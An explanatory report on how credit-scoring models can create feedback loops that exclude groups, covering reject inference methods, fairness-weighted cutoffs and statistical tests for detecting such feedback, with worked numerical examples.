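### One applicant over three rounds

The standard simple model of how lending changes borrowers comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. An applicant's score rises by a fixed amount after repayment, falls by a fixed amount after default, and stays the same after rejection. If ρ(*x*) is the chance that someone with score *x* repays, the expected change in an approved applicant's score is

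*c*₊ρ(*x*) + *c*₋(1 − ρ(*x*)),

where *c*₊ is the gain and *c*₋ is the penalty, a negative number. With a gain of 75 points and a penalty of 150, a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A person with an 80 percent chance gains 30 points on average, and a person with a 60 percent chance loses 15.

Lending to more people can therefore hurt them. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank required to approve two groups at equal rates may lend to so many people in the weaker group that the group's average score falls. A bank that only maximises profit does not cause such a fall if it is more cautious about lending than the borrowers' own interests require.

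*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a 2026 paper discussed below, also lets a score fall after rejection. In its main simulation, repayment adds 75 points, default subtracts 150 and rejection subtracts 50. The table applies these numbers to an applicant who starts with a score of 640. The normal cutoff is 620, but a strict lender uses 660 in the first round only. Unless otherwise noted, the applicant repays every loan.

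| What happens | Score after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff stays at 620 | 715 | 790 | 850 (the maximum) |
| Strict first round, and rejection leaves the score unchanged | 640 | 715 | 790 |
| Strict first round, and rejection costs 50 points | 590 | 540 | 490 |
| The cutoff stays at 620, but the applicant defaults on the first loan | 490 | 440 | 390 |

If rejection doesn't change the score, the strict round only sets the applicant back by one loan. If rejection lowers the score by 50 points, the applicant falls below the normal cutoff and never gets a loan, even though the lender restored that cutoff after one round and never retrained its model.

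A loss of 50 points per rejection seems too high for most people. The applicant in this example would still qualify in the second round after losing up to 20 points, and a single counted inquiry lowers a score by about five. Multiple applications could lower it further. Experian notes that an inquiry counts even when the lender denies the application, and that FICO combines inquiries only for car, home and student loans. If someone applies to five credit card companies after a rejection, FICO therefore counts five inquiries, each of which can lower the score by up to five points.

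In the model, a rejected applicant's score also cannot recover, although real scores often do when people pay their other bills. In Laufer and Paciorek's mortgage data, people who started with very low scores gained about 40 points in four years.

The default penalty is more realistic in the short run than in the long run. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) followed people who fell 90 days behind on a debt without going through bankruptcy or foreclosure. Their scores dropped by about 100 points at first, but five years later were only about 40 points below those of similar people who had not fallen behind.

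The model also assumes that a lower score always means a lower chance of repayment. In the model, an applicant whose score falls from 640 to 590 has become a worse risk, so the lender's later rejections may be accurate. Duarte and Fonseca's findings support this for people with earlier derogatory marks, but not for people with clean records, who lost points without defaulting more often.

### When lending to more people pays

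Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use the extended model to ask whether a lender that cares more about fairness can end up better off. These are the researchers who proposed worst-case training for rejected applicants. Their lender sets a separate cutoff for each of two groups so as to minimise

(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. They measure unfairness either as the rejection rate of the worse-off group, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, or as the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, which they call egalitarian.

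A lender normally chooses its cutoffs using the population as it is today. It accepts applicants down to the break-even point, where expected profit is zero. In the main simulation, the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so the break-even chance of repayment is 5/6, or about 83 percent.

Suppose an applicant is exactly at this point, and repaying one loan would raise the chance of repaying the next to 90 percent. The lender's expected profit on the next loan would then be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the lender can refuse the second and lose nothing more. Approving the first loan gives the lender an expected profit of 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in the next round. If the lender rejects the applicant, and the applicant's score stays the same or falls, that expected profit is zero.

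Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under the Rawlsian measure, if such a gain exists for the worse-off group, a policy that puts little or no weight on fairness has a fairer alternative. Once scores have changed, that alternative is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them.

They then simulated 500,000 applicants using FICO data. In the table, any fairness weight below the one shown does worse than some fairer policy. The last column gives the cutoff for Black applicants at that weight. When the lender ignores fairness, their cutoff is about 655. The cutoff for white applicants stays the same.

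| Points gained after repayment | Smallest fairness weight worth using | Cutoff for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

These results favour the lower cutoffs somewhat, because the comparison leaves out the lender's losses on the first loans, before scores have changed. An applicant with a 70 percent chance of repayment costs the lender 0.8 on average on the first loan, and later profits may not make up for that. A lender that added up both rounds would probably lower its cutoff less.

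The measure of fairness also matters. Under the egalitarian measure, the lender partly closes the gap by rejecting more white applicants, whose cutoff rises from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. Because most applicants are white, the lost business outweighs the gain from lending to more Black applicants, so the lender does best by ignoring fairness.

In another simulation, a lender can appear to improve by making its borrowers worse off. Credit scores fall by 150 points after a default and never rise. When the lender puts more weight on fairness, it approves more Black applicants who are likely to default, and their scores fall. If the lender measures its performance by the profit and loss from its loans, this never helps. If it instead counts wrong decisions, including rejections of people who would have repaid, its measured performance improves, because rejecting these applicants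 is more often correct once they have defaulted.

This result differs from Duarte and Fonseca's conclusion that accuracy discourages self-fulfilling defaults because the borrowers start in different positions. These applicants are already more likely to default than to repay, so further damage makes them easier to classify.

The model covers only one change in scores, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. Their lender also knows how repayment varies with the score, so it cannot lose evidence about a group.

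### How a denial could confirm itself

A temporary increase in the cutoff could both leave the lender with less evidence and harm borrowers. No study appears to have tested these two effects together, so what follows is an inference from separate findings.

Suppose a lender raises its cutoff for a year and stops lending to a group it used to approve. Some of the people it rejects apply elsewhere and their credit scores drop because of the added inquiries, or they remain in expensive debt. When the lender restores the old cutoff, it approves a few of them, and a larger share default than would have before. The lender adds these outcomes to its data and lowers its estimate of how likely the group is to repay. The new records are accurate and appear to justify the original denials, even though those denials helped cause the defaults.

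Even a small rise in defaults could matter if the lender has few loans to learn from. In the earlier example of a lender with 25 loans to a group, a rise of 3.2 percentage points would lower the group's repayment rate from 85 to 81.8 percent. The group would still clear the 80 percent cutoff, but the chance that the lender wrongly denies it would rise from about 16 to about 30 percent.

That calculation uses the effect of one extra inquiry on people with earlier derogatory marks, and a rejection may have a different effect. A group with clean records might suffer no damage. Some people might benefit from a rejection, because in Liu and colleagues' model a loan lowers the expected score of anyone who is unlikely enough to repay.

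If the damage does occur, the lender could not tell from new loans alone whether the group had always been this risky or had become riskier after the denials. It would also need records of similar borrowers from before the strict period and a way to account for changes in the economy since then.

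## Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with estimates, and Experian's *A Unique Approach to Reject Inference Design* (2018) calls it a standard practice. It could help a group that has dropped out of a lender's new loans by putting its members back into the training data, but the estimates usually come from the same model that rejected them.

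In the usual procedure, as MathWorks describes it for users of its scorecard software, the lender first fits a logistic regression to approved borrowers. The lender then uses this model to infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid, merges the two sets of records, fits a new model to all of them and validates the result. Methods differ mainly in how they infer these outcomes.

### Three ways to fill in an outcome

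*Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) works out what the common methods assume. One of them, fuzzy augmentation, counts each rejected applicant as part repayment and part default. If the model gives an applicant a 0.76 probability of repaying, that applicant counts as 0.76 of a repayment and 0.24 of a default.

Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that this changes nothing. Logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that, for every feature *x*,

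sum over all records of *x* × (outcome − predicted probability) = 0.

For a rejected applicant, the outcome added to the data equals the predicted probability, so the bracket is zero. The old coefficients therefore still satisfy the equation, and retraining produces the same model.

Hard labelling rounds the prediction instead. The lender picks a dividing line and counts everyone above it as a repayer and everyone below it as a defaulter. This does change the model, but it pushes the predicted probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and more data does not remove the error.

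In parcelling, the lender divides rejected applicants into bands by score. For each band, it multiplies the default rate its model predicts by a "prudence factor" and assigns defaults at the higher rate. With a factor of 1.15, which Ehrhardt and colleagues describe as common in-house practice, a predicted default rate of 20 percent becomes 23 percent. Lenders use the factor because loan officers may have rejected some people based on information missing from the data, such as supporting documents. The lender can't estimate the right factor or test the one it chose, because it doesn't know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

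### How a model can confirm its own mistake

In the earlier example, the group's true repayment rate is 85 percent, but after six defaults in 25 loans the lender rates it at 76 percent, below its cutoff of 80. Another 100 members now apply. The lender rejects them all and infers how they would have repaid.

| Method | Repayments the lender adds | New estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy augmentation | 76 of 100 | 76% |
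| Parcelling with a factor of 1.15 | about 72 of 100 | 73% |
| Hard labelling, dividing line at 80% | 0 of 100 | 15% |
| Hard labelling, dividing line at 50% | 100 of 100 | 95% |

None of these estimates contains any information about the 100 people. Hard labelling at 80 percent makes a slightly low estimate look like overwhelming evidence against the group. Hard labelling at 50 percent leads the lender to approve the group again, which happens to be correct in this case, but it would do the same for a group the model rated at 60 percent.

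Fuzzy augmentation can delay a correction if the lender keeps the inferred records. Suppose the lender later makes ten loans to the group and all are repaid. Using only real loans, the estimated repayment rate rises to 29 out of 35, or 83 percent, and the group qualifies. If the 100 inferred outcomes are still in the data, the estimate rises only to 78 percent and the group still doesn't qualify.

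Parcelling can raise a group's estimated default rate in every round of retraining, even with no new defaults. If the lender uses its latest model to re-estimate the same 100 outcomes in each round, the rate climbs from 24 percent to 36 percent after five rounds and 44 percent after ten. Starting each round from a model fitted only to real loans would prevent this.

Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, argues that inferring rejected applicants' outcomes from a model of approved loans adds no information. *Reject Inference* (2025), a proposal for a study of LendingClub data, raises the worry that these methods could amplify unfairness if protected groups are over-represented among the rejected.

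### When approved loans are enough

Tom also finds that a model built only on approved loans extrapolates quite well to rejected applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues explain when this should happen. If recorded features fully account for the lender's past decisions, and repayment follows the formula the lender is fitting, logistic regression on approved borrowers gives the right answer with enough data, so reject inference is unnecessary.

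The second condition rarely holds exactly. When it fails, a lender could in theory give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected ones. This method, called reweighting, works only if every type of applicant has some chance of approval, but Ehrhardt and colleagues note that lenders never finance some types, such as people without jobs.

Researchers tested methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid on three sets of loans from the consumer finance arm of the French bank Crédit Agricole, one with about 200,000 files and two with about 30,000. They applied a higher cutoff to people who had already received loans, hid the outcomes of those who fell below it, and checked how well each method ranked everyone. No method was significantly better than ignoring the rejected applicants across all three sets. All of them did badly when the simulated cutoff was high.

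The test resembles a lender tightening its standards, although it leaves out anyone Crédit Agricole had originally rejected. It also helps explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reject inference works, since the same method can help on one portfolio and hurt on another.

### A loop of 500 rounds

Self-learning is a more cautious form of hard labelling. It labels only the rejected applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is very high or very low, adds them to the training data, refits the model and repeats. A wrong label can still cause further errors, because the model that assigns the next labels is trained on it.

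Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, introduced a version called bias-aware self-learning, which extends their *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). It first discards the rejected applicants who differ most from past borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they would add little. A simple logistic regression then labels some of the rest, more of them as defaulters than as repayers, assuming that defaults are more common among the rejected. A more powerful method, gradient-boosted decision trees, learns from the enlarged data and makes the lending decisions. The process stops when the model's estimated performance no longer improves.

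They tried this on a simulated lender that enters a new market with no repayment data. The lender chooses its first borrowers using a score like a credit bureau's. Then, in each of 500 rounds, it fits a model to all its loans so far, approves the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, and adds their outcomes to its data. They also fit a reference model to the outcomes of all applicants, including the rejected ones.

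Kozodoi and colleagues compared the models by the default rate among the applicants each would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 percent. Over 100 simulations, the model trained only on approved borrowers had a default rate about 6 percentage points higher than the reference model's. It improved as its data grew but remained worse than the reference. Bias-aware self-learning closed about a quarter of the gap, or 1.5 points.

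#### Where it stops helping

In the simulations, bias-aware self-learning improved the model only when the lender approved fewer than about 20 percent of applicants. In that population, 30 percent of applicants would repay. If more would repay, the method would also help at higher approval rates. The gains also shrank when repayers and defaulters had similar features, because the method then mislabeled more applicants.

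Kozodoi and colleagues let staff override some of the model's decisions using a feature the model couldn't see. Once staff changed more than about a fifth of decisions, the Heckman model, an older method that estimates approval and repayment together, did better than the other method. With few overrides, it did very badly. A lender therefore needs to know how it made its past decisions before choosing between the two.

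The loop does not raise a cutoff or follow a particular group, so its results describe average performance, not persistent exclusion. The method's design gives some reason to doubt that it would bring an excluded group back. The first step may discard the group's members if they look unlike the lender's current borrowers. If it keeps them, the labelling model may rate them too low and mark them as defaulters. In tests on real loans, discarding applicants contributed more to the method's success than any other step, so much of its advantage comes from not guessing about the hardest cases.

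*Balancing Performance and Inclusion* proposes a similar method that labels rejected applicants only if they resemble known cases and the prediction is clear. It reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

### A test on randomly approved loans

Most studies of reject inference test their methods on approved borrowers, even though the methods are meant to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues instead had data on 1,967 applicants whom Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random for small loans in Spain. Of these borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had approved in the normal way.

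The researchers trained models on 39,579 ordinary loans, with or without inferred outcomes for 18,047 rejected applicants, and tested them on the random sample.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
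| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning did best, with 1.8 fewer defaults per 100 loans than a model that ignored rejected applicants. Hard labelling and parcelling raised AUC slightly but did not lower the default rate. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter was much worse than ignoring them. There was no reference model with everyone's outcomes, so the one-quarter recovery figure applies only to the simulation.

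Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders would gain more from measuring their models' performance more accurately. In the simulation, a lender that tested its model on approved borrowers would have expected a default rate of 1.4 percent, but the rate on a representative sample was 21 percent.

Their method for measuring a scoring model's performance also uses inferred outcomes. It draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant, using the probability from the current or an earlier scoring model, and then calculates the performance measure on all applicants, accepted and rejected. It repeats this many times and averages the results. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011.

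The approach still worked when the researchers added random errors to the probabilities or shifted them all in one direction. They did not test an error confined to one group. If the current model wrongly gives a group a 20 percent chance of repayment, the draws will label most of its members as defaulters, and a new model that rejects them will appear to be correct.

### Rising accuracy and falling recall

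Kozodoi and colleagues' method helped over many rounds of retraining, but other forms of reject inference may not. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested several of them in a retraining cycle, using two machine-learning methods and three real datasets (Default, LendingClub and PPDai). In some models, accuracy improved while recall collapsed, so a lender watching accuracy would believe its system was getting better.

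Recall here is the share of defaulters whom the model rejects, and accuracy is the share of all applicants it classifies correctly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates treat the fall in recall as a loss of "rejection quality", the ability to screen out defaulters.

When most people repay, a model's accuracy can easily rise while its recall, the share of defaulters it rejects, falls. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would default. A model that rejects 100 of the defaulters and 100 of the repayers has an accuracy of 80 percent and a recall of 50 percent. If a later model rejects only 20 defaulters and 5 repayers, accuracy rises to 81.5 percent and recall falls to 10 percent.

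Hard labelling could push a model in this direction. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that where defaults are uncommon, even most rejected applicants have a predicted chance of repayment above one half. If the lender draws the line at one half, it adds these applicants to its data as repayers, and defaults make up a smaller share of the next model's training data.

Missing records can also produce the same pattern without a change in the model. Suppose a lender using the first model calculates its figures from everyone in its data. It starts with all 1,000 outcomes, then uses the same model on 1,000 similar applicants and adds outcomes only for the 800 it approves, of whom 700 repay. Measured accuracy rises from 80 to 83 percent, but measured recall falls from 50 to 33 percent because every defaulter added to the data is one the model wrongly approved.

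In an earlier study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), the lender used no reject inference, and recall meant the share of repayers whom the model approved. Recall rose as the lender retrained, while accuracy usually slipped. They attribute the rise to missing records, since wrongly rejected repayers stopped entering the data and so made up a smaller share of it. If the recall figures in the 2026 study come from similar records, part of the collapse may have the same cause.

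A collapse in recall means the lender approves too many people who default, which is a different failure from persistent exclusion. A lender could make both mistakes at once with different groups. The 2026 study is good evidence that accuracy can mislead a lender that relies on inferred outcomes, but it doesn't show that reject inference keeps creditworthy groups out.

#### Approving a few rejected applicants

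Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose replacing some of the guesses with real outcomes. The lender approves a fraction of the applicants it would have rejected and sees whether they repay. In their experiments, approving 2 to 5 percent of them was enough to reveal how severe the feedback was, at almost no cost.

Accuracy was highest when the lender approved no would-be rejects at random, while rejection quality improved when it approved some. A likely reason is that accuracy counts the extra defaults as errors but barely reflects what the lender learns from them. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 of 5,000 applicants, and 60 percent of those 1,000 would default. Approving 50 of them at random produces about 30 defaults and 20 repayments. That is ten more wrong decisions than rejecting them all, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. But the lender now has 30 examples of the defaulters it had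 stopped seeing, which can help its next model recognise others.

Approving 2 to 5 percent of rejected applicants may not be enough to learn about a small group. If a lender rejects 50 of the group's members a year, it would make only one to three loans to them, far fewer than the 25 that gave unreliable results in the earlier example.

### What a German bank's records leave open

Some reject inference methods try to learn about rejected applicants from a shadow variable instead of the model's own predictions. A shadow variable is a characteristic that helps predict repayment but that the lender did not use in its decisions.

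Suppose a lender ignores how long applicants have lived at their address. Among its approved borrowers, 60 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters are long-term residents. If applicants are otherwise alike, the same percentages should hold among the people it rejected. The lender can see that 40 percent of rejected applicants are long-term residents, so the share *q* who would have repaid must satisfy

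0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.4,

which gives *q* = 0.5. The lender has learned that half of the people it rejected would have repaid, without lending to any of them.

The method becomes unreliable if the characteristic barely predicts repayment. If 41 percent of repayers and 40 percent of defaulters were long-term residents, a share of 40.5 percent among rejected applicants would again imply that half of them would have repaid. But an error of half a percentage point in that share would move the estimate to 0 or 100 percent.

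*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) found this problem in a 2013 study by Bücker and others. The study used data from a German bank that had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and approved 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. It used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no effect on the bank's decisions. But months at the current address also had almost no connection with repayment, scoring 0.33 on a standard test of predictive strength where the usual minimum is 10.

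None of the other 12 characteristics in the bank's scorecard would have served better. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment strongly enough, but the bank had relied on it heavily. In a much larger set of 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014, Bücker found that the decisions depended on all six characteristics tested. This is expected, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them.

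The 2013 study estimated that the odds of approval were about 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for a similar applicant who would default. Bücker's recalculated range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and may still be too narrow. We can't tell from the bank's records whether it was barely selective or almost perfect at spotting defaulters.

Reweighting would not have solved the problem either. The bank approved 63.4 percent of existing customers who applied but only 6.5 percent of new ones, so a few approved newcomers would have to represent many rejected ones. The largest weight on a single borrower was 307. Leaving out new customers makes the weights more reasonable, but the bank most needs to learn about those customers.

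Bücker also asked what the bank could conclude if it assumed only that, among existing customers with the same recorded characteristics, it had been at most 1.65 times as likely to approve a good applicant as a bad one. Valdrighi and colleagues similarly put limits on rejected applicants' chances of repaying. Under Bücker's assumption, only one of nine apparently significant effects on repayment still had a clear direction after allowing for sampling error: people in the lowest credit bureau class were less likely to repay.

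These results are compatible with the gains at Monedo. Monedo's approvals were fully automated and it recorded 2,409 features for each applicant, so its data probably accounted for most of its decisions. A lender whose staff use other information is in a weaker position, and Ehrhardt and colleagues note that such a lender can't test from its own records how much that information mattered. Monedo's random loans also let the researchers test which method worked. Hard labelling would have looked like a small improvement on AUC alone, but the random loans showed that it would have slightly raised the default rate.

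## Tests for feedback and for a hidden excluded group

A lender has a decision on file for every applicant, so it can calculate any group's approval rate without knowing who would have repaid, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out. Anyone who checks these rates will see if a known group's rate falls to zero after the lender raises its cutoff and stays there after the old cutoff is restored. The lender's accuracy figures are less useful for detecting this, since observed AUC can rise while a group is shut out.

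Approval rates don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender also has to calculate these rates for the right group, which may be defined by a combination of features that nobody has thought to check.

### Comparing approvals before and after

The most useful comparison is between the periods before and after the strict cutoff, because while it is in force some groups will lose far more approvals than others even if the model is sound. According to *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, the median credit score is 743 for white people, 671 for Hispanic people and 604 for Black people. Raising a lender's minimum score from 600 to 660 moves it from just below the Black median to well above it, but still leaves it far below the white median.

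Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of renters under 30 in the first year, 10 percent in the second year under a stricter cutoff, and none in the third year after restoring the old cutoff. If everyone else's approval rate has recovered by then, the retrained model is a likely cause, although the young renters who apply may also have changed.

This works for groups the lender has thought of, but checking every combination of features is much harder. Suppose the lender records ten features, divides each into four bands and receives 10,000 applications a year.

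| Features combined | Number of subgroups | Average applicants in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 720 | 625 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 156 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 39 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 10 |

Small subgroups produce false alarms. If the lender approves 40 percent of every kind of applicant, a subgroup of ten will have no approvals about 0.6 percent of the time. With 258,048 subgroups of that size, chance alone would make about 1,560 appear to be shut out.

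Testing for a fall in approvals has the same problem. A test at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 2,700 of the 53,760 four-feature subgroups even if nothing had changed. The lender can avoid these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but then it will miss real exclusions. If a subgroup went from 16 approvals among 39 applicants to none among 39, the probability of a drop like that by chance would be about two in a million. The test would still miss it, because with so many comparisons the threshold is about one in a million.

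A lender that has kept its old model can avoid most of this. It can run the old and new models on the same applications, with the same cutoff, and list everyone the old model would approve and the new one would deny. Neither luck nor changes in who applies can affect the result, because both models score the same applications. The lender can then look for what the people on the list have in common, for instance by fitting a decision tree, which splits people by one feature after another. This could reveal a group like Chien and colleagues' applicants under 35 without a credit card.

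The comparison shows which decisions retraining has changed, but not which model is right. The group's finances may really have worsened since the old model was fitted. If the old model already denied the group, as in most of Chien and colleagues' simulations, the two models will agree and the list will be empty.

### Adding noise to live predictions

An experiment can show whether a model's predictions affect its own later predictions. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) proposed one for a search engine. Their example is a model that predicts whether a web page is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features pages with high predictions, those pages get more clicks, which raises their predictions further.

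Comparing one round's predictions with the next would not reveal this. A page with a high prediction today will usually have a high one tomorrow because it is the same page. In lending, someone with a steady job and few debts will score well two years in a row whether or not the first score had any effect.

Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random amount, or noise, to each prediction before the system uses it. Nothing about the page determines the noise, so if tomorrow's predictions tend to be higher where today's noise was positive, the published predictions must have caused the difference. In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback, β, is estimated as

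β̂ = (covariance of the next prediction with the noise) / (variance of the noise).

If adding 0.1 to a prediction raises the next one by 0.02 on average, β is 0.2. Without feedback, β is 0.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly

(standard deviation of the next predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √*n*),

where *n* is the number of cases. Suppose the next predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.1. With 100,000 cases the standard error is about 0.03, and a β of 0.2 stands out clearly. With 1,500 cases it is about 0.26, and the same feedback would be lost in the random variation.

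The test becomes more precise if the analyst first subtracts the part of the next prediction that today's prediction explains. If this halves the standard deviation, the analyst needs only a quarter as many cases. Wager and colleagues also extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a particular prediction, which matters for any system with a cutoff.

#### The experiments

The pilot study used a classifier that was running in a search engine, but the feedback was artificial. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 historical records, fitted the model to half of them and added feedback to the other half. Each of about six rules raised one of a record's features in the next period if that feature was already high and the current prediction was positive. They ran this process for five periods with a noise level of 0.1 in log-odds.

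The estimate recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The test was fairly hard because its rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds an amount that depends on the last prediction. The estimates were accurate in all six further simulations, which met this assumption and each had 100,000 pairs of predictions and noise of 0.25. One of the six had no feedback, and the method correctly found none.

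These results show that the method can measure feedback of a known size. They don't include a case in which it discovered feedback that nobody had planted.

### Why noise can miss an excluded group

A small change to an applicant's score alters the lending decision only if the score is already close to the cutoff. The table applies the two noise levels from the experiments to a lender with a cutoff of 0.80.

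| Applicant's rating | Chance that noise of 0.1 leads to approval | Chance that noise of 0.25 leads to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.76 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.70 | practically zero | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | practically zero | practically zero |

A group rated at 0.76, as in the earlier example of 25 loans, would get a few approvals, but a group rated at 0.50 would get none. The test would then find no feedback, because the noise had not changed any decisions for that group. Much larger noise would get some of them approved, but the lender would then in effect be approving applicants at random. Noise also makes the lender reject some applicants just above the cutoff.

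The test can also miss feedback from lost evidence, which works through retraining. Wager and colleagues hold the model fixed, so their test detects feedback through a person's own features, such as a credit score that falls after a denial. Suppose instead that a member of an excluded group gets a loan because of noise and repays it. When the lender refits its model, her repayment raises the estimate for everyone in the group, including people whose noise was negative. The test compares people with different noise, so it would show little or no difference between them, even though the loan had changed the model.

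A lender could get around this by randomising whole branches or regions instead of individual applicants, and fitting a separate model to each set. If the models with noise came to rate a group higher than the models without it, the lender would have found feedback through its training data. The test would need many more loans, since each branch or region would count as roughly one case. No one appears to have tried this.

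#### Randomising the prediction itself

Lenders often watch for drift, a change over time in their applicants or in how borrowers repay. After a recession and a strict cutoff, a lender would want to know whether its own model caused the change. Ordinary drift detectors can't show this, according to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024).

Their alternative replaces some of the model's predictions with a checkerboard pattern. It splits a feature into bands, gives alternate bands positive and negative predictions, and swaps them after a set number of cases. If people in a band become more common after positive predictions and less common after negative ones, the predictions are influencing who appears. This would help a lender detect whether a group stops applying after many denials. In simulations without any feedback, the test falsely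 detected it in up to 20 percent of runs. The test also became less sensitive when the ordinary model handled more cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, instead test whether predictions change outcomes. They assign one of two predictions at random and compare the results. A lender might randomly give similar borrowers one of two risk grades, and therefore different interest rates, to see whether the worse grade causes more defaults. For a test at the 5 percent level, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

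*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²),

where *s* is the sum of the two default rates and *d* is the difference between them.

If the worse grade raised defaults from 20 to 23.2 percent, similar to the effect Duarte and Fonseca found for one inquiry, the test would need about 2,540 borrowers in each group to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 21 percent, it would need about 25,000 in each group. With half as many borrowers, the expected difference would be exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would detect a real effect only about half the time.

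The test also needs an outcome for everyone in it, so it can't include people who don't get a loan. Gower-Winter and Krempl also note that outcomes that take years to arrive delay the result, and that an effect that differs between kinds of people may cancel out in the average, so finding no difference doesn't prove there is no feedback.

### Following rejected applicants' other debts

Someone who is denied a mortgage may still have a credit card or a car loan. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used these debts to study rejected mortgage applicants. Of all the tests, this one comes closest to showing, without making new loans, whether denials were deserved.

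Blattner and Nelson used records from the credit bureau TransUnion covering 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. The records didn't include rejections, so they inferred them. They counted a mortgage lender's hard inquiry as an application, and an application with no new mortgage in the following three quarters as a rejection. This gave them about 20 million approved and 27 million rejected applicants, though some of those counted as rejected had probably changed their minds.

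Ninety-one percent of the rejected applicants had some other credit in the next two years. Among those, 36 percent fell at least 90 days behind on an account, compared with 9.5 percent of approved applicants. Lenders were therefore right that the people they rejected were riskier on average, but nearly two thirds of those with other credit did not fall that far behind on any account.

#### How well other debts predict mortgage default

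Blattner and Nelson looked for payments at least 90 days late on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit lines. They could check this measure on about 19 million approved applicants, whose mortgages they could also follow.

| | Did not default on the mortgage | Defaulted on the mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Kept up with other debts | 17,244,537 | 685,306 |
| Fell 90 days behind on other debts | 520,148 | 371,583 |

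Forty-two percent of the people who fell behind on other debts also defaulted on their mortgages, compared with 3.8 percent of those who kept up. Falling behind on other debts is therefore informative about mortgage default, but it identifies only 35 percent of mortgage defaulters. Counting anyone 30 days late would identify 56 percent, but fewer than three in ten of the people flagged would be mortgage defaulters.

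This makes the measure too weak to show whether a lender should have approved a particular person, but it is better suited to comparing groups. Suppose a lender stopped approving a group after a strict year, then finds in credit bureau records that 8 percent of the group's rejected members later fell behind on other debts, compared with 12 percent of the people it approved just above the cutoff. The lender would have good reason to suspect that it was rejecting people who would have repaid.

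It would still not be proof. The rejected applicants had no mortgage to pay, which may have made their other debts easier to manage. On the other hand, the denial may have damaged their credit and caused some of the missed payments.

### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Blattner and Nelson used the same measure to test how well a credit score, VantageScore 3.0, ranks all mortgage applicants, including those who were rejected. They compared minority applicants with others, and the lowest-income quarter of applicants with the rest. The last two columns of the table come from a model of mortgage lending that they fitted to the data.

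| Applicants | AUC of the credit score | Approval rate | Share of rejections that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 54.5% | 3.2% |
| Minority | 0.805 | 37.4% | 9.7% |
| Higher-income | 0.868 | 53.5% | 3.2% |
| Low-income | 0.787 | 35.7% | 6.2% |

The score is less accurate for both disadvantaged groups, possibly because it uses a single formula fitted mostly to other people. Blattner and Nelson tested this explanation by building their own models from up to 219 items in the credit reports of 364,979 applicants. Fitting a separate model to each group barely helped. With their most accurate method, the gap in AUC between minority and non-minority applicants was 0.047 for a shared model and 0.048 for separate ones. Giving both groups equal weight in the training data also made little difference.

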